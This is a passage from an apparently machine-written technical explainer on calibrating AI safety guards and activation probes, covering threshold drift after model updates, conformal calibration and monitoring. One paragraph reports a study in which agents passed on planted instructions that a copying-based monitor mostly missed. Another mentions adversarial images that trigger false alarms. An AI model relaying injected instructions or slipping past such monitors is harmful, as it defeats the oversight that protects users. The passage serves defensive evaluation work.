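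Reducing the number of flags matters because a person has to look at each one. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* says reviewers can use the scores to decide which images to examine first. OpenAI requires human review of the results and gives access only to organisations that can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. UA.News reports that individual developers without training in this kind of review won't get access. ROOST's free software, Coop, supplies the review queue, the record of decisions and the reporting link, so a small organisation can meet the conditions without building its own system.

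Human review protects people from being falsely accused because of a classifier error, and the reviewers' decisions provide the labels for measuring precision. Review does not help with images the classifier misses, because they never reach the queue. Reviewing flagged images also harms the reviewers, so halving the queue reduces that harm as well as saving staff time.

According to the card, OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. A deployer could extract still frames and score each one, but every frame adds a chance of a false alarm, as every window does with HaloGuard. The image results would also not predict the error rate for a whole video.

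### What outside researchers make of the card

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the card advances child safety. A safety team can use precision and recall at different settings to choose a threshold and plan how many reviewers it needs. Developers can see which weaknesses to work on, and funders can see where more research is needed. Rodriguez and colleagues also cite evidence from other areas of image recognition that publishing such results reduced racial bias.

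They mostly criticize other developers, who publish no cards, so nobody can tell whether rival classifiers treat Black children better or worse. A classifier trained on different data, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, probably has different weaknesses. They expect OpenAI to investigate the cause of the racial gap and demonstrate an improvement. They also want better performance across age groups and a better classification system than US racial categories, which don't measure physical appearance.

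One of the co-authors, Camille François, works at ROOST, which was a launch partner. That is a reason to want results from people with no stake in the product, though it doesn't undermine the argument for disclosure. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

### What to ask of any guard's documentation

OpenAI's card covers most of what a deployer needs to know about a guard, and its section headings make a good starting list. The questions below add points that were unclear for the guards in earlier sections.

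- Which version did the developer test, and can a hosted model change without notice?
- What exactly counts as a violation, and who applied the labels?
- What is in the training data, and how did the developer remove copies and near-copies from the test set?
- What are recall and the false-positive rate at each recommended threshold, with the number of items behind them? HaloGuard's cards give two different thresholds for the same results.
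- How do those rates vary by language, format and the people affected?
- For live results, what were the dates, the sampling rule, the base rate and the number of items reviewed?
- Did anyone review unflagged items? If not, any claim about live recall is relative or a guess.
- Which other versions did the developer consider, and what decided between them?
- Which uses and inputs has nobody tested, and which decisions need a person?
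- How does the guard hold up against deliberate evasion, and how much delay does it add? OpenAI's card has no separate section on either.

A deployer can check many of the answers about an open-weight guard on its own data. It can't recover the training data, the rejected versions or the labelling rules from the weights, so it should insist on seeing those before adopting the guard.

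## What happens to a fixed threshold when the model or the traffic changes

The error rates on a model card apply to one version of a guard, at one threshold, on one kind of traffic. Over a year, a deployer may replace the model and gain new users but keep the same threshold. Probes are especially sensitive to changes in the main model because they classify its internal activations instead of text. When the main model changes, those activations change too, even if users send the same messages.

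### Frozen probes and updated models

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, published in November 2026, Shire and Kim measured the effect on open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, like the one in Anthropic's cascade, on 3,200 prompts each. They then scored a separate set of harmless prompts and chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 1% of them. With 1,000 harmless prompts, that threshold lies near the tenth-highest score.

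They then replaced the model with a later release and left the probe unchanged. They counted the guardrail as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled ("fails closed") or fell to half or less ("fails open").

An invented example shows how this can happen while the probe ranks prompts as well as before. Ten harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and five harmful ones score 8.5, 9.5, 11, 12 and 13. The guardrail flags scores of 10 or more. An update then either raises all the scores by 3 or lowers them all by 3.

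| | Harmless flagged | Harmful flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update, threshold 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 0.94 |
| Every score 3 higher, threshold 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0.94 |
| Every score 3 lower, threshold 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 0.94 |
| Every score 3 higher, threshold 13 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 0.94 |

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Moving the threshold by the same amount restores the original error rates.

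### How often the threshold failed

Shire and Kim tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 tests. Nine were raw-text tests, where the models received prompts without the formatting that chat models expect. Most of these covered updates from a base model, which only continues text, to the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The other nine were chat-format tests, mostly of updates from one instruction-following version to another.

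The threshold failed in eight of the nine raw-text tests and three of the nine chat-format tests. A selection of the results:

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Recall before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct (raw text) | × 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct (raw text) | × 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
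| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | × 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | × 0.9 | 82.8%, 81.4% | 0.987, 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier differs slightly from the ratio of those two rates because it is an average over many random splits of the prompts. On 100,000 harmless requests, the increase would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. The Mistral Instruct update is more dangerous because it halved recall while reducing false alarms, so a deployer who monitored only complaints from blocked users would have thought the guard had improved.

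The chat-format tests are a better guide to a live service, since few deployers would swap a base model for a chat model without retesting the guardrail. But three failures in nine is a small sample, and two of the three updates also changed how the prompt was formatted. It is also uncertain whether an update will make the guardrail fail open or closed. When Shire and Kim read the activations at the end of the prompt instead of averaging them over the user's message, the Llama update made the guardrail fail open rather than closed.

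An acceptable average false-positive rate can also hide harm to particular users. Updating Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini raised the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's prompts, which sound dangerous but are safe, 2.2 times as often.

When scores for harmless inputs rise, a stricter threshold's false-positive rate grows by a larger factor. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising the mean by one standard deviation reduces that gap to 1.33 and increases the rate to 9.2%. The same shift raises a 5% rate to 26%, which is a smaller multiple but adds many more false alarms. In Shire and Kim's tests, 11 of 18 thresholds failed at the 1% target and 6 of 18 at the 5% target.

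Most updates changed the spread of the scores as well as their mean. Shire and Kim tested whether these changes explained the new false-positive rates in 63 combinations of update and layer from the chat-format tests. When they allowed for both changes, they reproduced the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 combinations, compared with 46 when they allowed only for the change in mean.

### Finding and repairing the damage

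A deployer who checked only ranking would have missed nearly all of this damage. Shire and Kim tested an alarm that goes off if AUC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. Across 156 combinations of update and layer in the raw-text tests, the alarm caught 1.9% of the damaged cases. Rescoring the stored harmless prompts and counting how many crossed the threshold caught 93.6% of them and cleared 88.6% of the undamaged cases. Rescoring requires no new labels and only one pass through the updated model.

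The count makes some mistakes because so few prompts lie near a strict threshold. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless items needed:

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p),

where p is the target false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error. Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 harmless prompts, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the margin is about 63% either way, so a measured rate of 1.5% may be due to chance.

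Shire and Kim compared several repairs that need no new labels. The figures below are for the nine raw-text tests, and 1.0 means the false-positive rate equals the target.

| Repair | False-positive rate, relative to target |
|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Keep flagging the same share of live traffic, harmful share steady at 1% | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| The same, harmful share rising from 1% to 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 |
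| Rescale the activations using live traffic | 4.7 to 24.4 |

Resetting the threshold on known harmless prompts clearly works best. Keeping the share of flagged traffic constant works only while the amount of harmful traffic is constant. If harmful requests become five times as common, they take up most of the allowed flags, so the threshold rises, the guardrail becomes more lenient, and recall falls to between 21% and 32%.

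Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the old recall. For the Mistral base model, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The 79.1% recall in the earlier table came with a 15% false-positive rate.

Some updates also damage the ranking, which changing the threshold cannot fix. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on two models. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the tests after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after quantization, which stores the model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Probes for personal information had large drops most often, in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that predict refusals.

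In a follow-up test, Duan repaired every damaged probe by mapping the new model's activations onto the old model's, without using labels. However, Duan measured success by AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. When Shire and Kim tried this kind of repair, one version left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. A deployer who realigns a probe should therefore reset its threshold afterwards.

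Safety training can raise a probe's false-positive rate more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Shire and Kim found that after 25 steps of training on safety data, a Mistral probe's false-positive rate was 21 times its target at the worst-affected layer. After the same number of steps on general instructions, it was 1.6 times the target. They trained only one model on each dataset, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

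### Guards that read text

A guard such as Llama Guard gives a user's message the same score whichever main model is used. Its operating point moves when someone retrains or replaces the guard, as Astroware does weekly with HaloGuard. The style of the main model's answers can also change, which alters the input to a guard that checks responses.

Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, proposes translating each new version's raw scores onto a fixed scale, where a score of 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate and a score of 0.5 to a 0.1% rate. The developer refits the translation on harmless items at every release, so customers can keep their thresholds. In a test on credit-card fraud, the 0.5 mark gave a false-positive rate of 0.1005% on 139,315 legitimate transactions that Berlin had not used for fitting. This supports the translation for a single version of one detector,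 but it doesn't show whether the rates stay stable over a series of releases.

The method does not measure detection quality, which needs a separate test. A new version of the classifier could have the same false-positive rate at every threshold but catch half as much harmful content.

### When only the traffic changes

A threshold can also fail when only the traffic changes. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, studied a guardrail that compares an AI agent's email reply with the records the agent has read, and treats heavy copying as a sign that the agent is passing on a planted instruction. Xiao set the threshold using 192 harmless replies each from GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the guardrail flagged none of them. On another 192 harmless replies from each model, written from new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 from Luna (7.8%) and 69 from Sol (35.9%).

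If the 192 calibration replies had been independent, zero alerts would have put the true rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 24 templates, and zero alerts in 24 independent cases would allow a rate of up to 12%. Luna's result is therefore less surprising than it looks, though Sol's still shows a real change. Xiao changed the templates and the formats together, so the test can't separate their effects.

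Resetting this threshold would not fix the guardrail, because the score measures copying and people often have good reasons to ask for a quotation. Luna had also written 19 replies carrying a planted instruction that later agents followed. The default threshold caught 11 of them, and the higher, calibrated threshold caught one. Raising it again to stop the new false alarms could only lower that number.

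Length is another common change. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set thresholds for cyberattack probes on short prompts and then tried prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. These are three of the designs they tested at Google DeepMind:

| Probe design | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
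|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Sum of the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Highest average over a short stretch | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Averaging token scores dilutes a short attack in a long document, while using only the highest-scoring tokens makes false alarms more likely as documents get longer. The third design looks for a short stretch of suspicious text and needs no separate threshold for long prompts. Changing how scores are combined can therefore help more than resetting the threshold.

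Agents add a further complication because one task may involve many checks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, counted alarms over ten attempts at each task and set thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate. On new tasks, the rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao recommends calibrating on whole tasks because a false alarm interrupts a task. Ten attempts at one task also count as only one independent case.

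### Conformal calibration and what it promises

Conformal calibration is a way of setting a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee about false alarms. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied it to filters for phishing and spam in October 2026. The deployer freezes the classifier, scores n legitimate emails that played no part in its training, and computes for each new email

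p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1).

The filter flags the email if p is no larger than the target false-positive rate. Suppose there are 999 calibration emails and the target is 1%. If seven calibration scores are at or above the email's own, p = 8 / 1,000 = 0.8% and the filter flags it. If twelve are, p = 13 / 1,000 = 1.3% and the email goes through. In effect, the filter flags any email that scores above a threshold equal to the tenth-highest calibration score.

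The guarantee follows from how the emails rank. If a new legitimate email is of the same kind as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 1%. Ties can only make that chance smaller. The number p is not the probability that the email is legitimate.

The 1% is an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give a higher rate. With only 100 calibration emails, the false-positive rate in Bista and colleagues' test averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. They recommend at least 1,000. Gao requires a stronger guarantee, 95% confidence that the chosen threshold itself meets the target. For a 5% target, that takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, whereas the conformal rule can start flagging with 19.

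Bista and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data, using a 1% target and 7,991 test emails:

| Classifier | Ordinary threshold: false positives, recall | Conformal threshold: false positives, recall |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

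All three conformal thresholds met the target, but GPT-4o lost more than a third of its recall. It gave only ten different scores, which left many emails tied, and the threshold had to move past a large group of them at once. Averaging three runs gave finer scores and a recall of 73.2%. The language models are old, but any guard that gives its confidence as a round number may have the same problem.

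The guarantee applies only to legitimate traffic. It sets no minimum for recall, so even a useless classifier would satisfy it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes thresholds that limit missed detections instead, but they produce more false alarms. Setting such a threshold requires representative harmful examples, which are much harder to collect than harmless ones.

The guarantee also assumes that new legitimate traffic resembles the calibration sample. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on Enron's emails and tested it on legitimate mail from another collection, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, twice the target. If 3% of legitimate traffic is of a kind absent from the calibration sample, the guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4%, because the filter might flag all of that 3%. Updating the classifier voids the guarantee, so the deployer has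 to rescore the calibration emails with the new version before relying on the guarantee again.

People can also trigger false alarms deliberately. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed that subtly altered harmless images can make image guards reject legitimate requests.

### Monitoring, resetting and rolling back

Few standards exist for monitoring an AI system after launch, and NIST (2026) reports repeated calls for guidance on methods. For a guard, the simplest signal is the share of requests it flags, broken down by language, length and product. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.09% of requests. Doubling the false-positive rate raises that share to 2.09%, which is easy to see, but halving recall lowers it only to 1.04%, which looks like noise.

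Live flags therefore can't replace stored test prompts. The deployer should rerun its private test set, harmless and harmful prompts alike, before any change to the guard, the main model under a probe, the template or the serving software. With a hosted guard, it should also do so on a schedule. Comparing the results with live traffic helps to identify the fault:

| What the deployer sees | Probable cause | Response |
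|---|---|---|
| Stored harmless prompts cross the threshold more or less often, but recall at the target false-positive rate is unchanged | An update moved the scores | Reset the threshold on the stored harmless prompts |
| Recall at the target false-positive rate has fallen | The guard separates harmful from harmless prompts less well | Roll back, then retrain or realign |
| Stored prompts give the old results, but reviewers find more false alarms in live traffic | New kinds of harmless traffic | Add reviewed examples to the harmless set, then reset or retrain |
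| Stored prompts give the old results, and reviewers confirm more harmful requests | More misuse | Keep the threshold |

The last two cases look the same in the flag rate, so somebody has to review a sample before anyone touches the threshold.

Resetting the threshold after every small fluctuation would mostly be reacting to sampling error, and each new threshold needs testing. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which concerns agents' tool calls, suggests measuring how far traffic has moved from the calibration sample and recalibrating when the shift nears the size at which the old threshold would exceed its error limit. A deployer can estimate that size by testing the frozen threshold on samples that differ more and more from the calibration sample. Duan advises that a deployer who fine-tunes the model a probe is built on should retest without waiting for a warning sign.

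A rollback is the right response when a new version loses recall, or when it blocks many legitimate users and no new threshold has been tested. The deployer has to restore the main model, probe, template and threshold together, because applying an old threshold to new scores is the problem the rollback is meant to fix. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the deployer needs a second guard that it has already tested. Rolling back doesn't help when the traffic has changed, because the old version would receive the same new requests.
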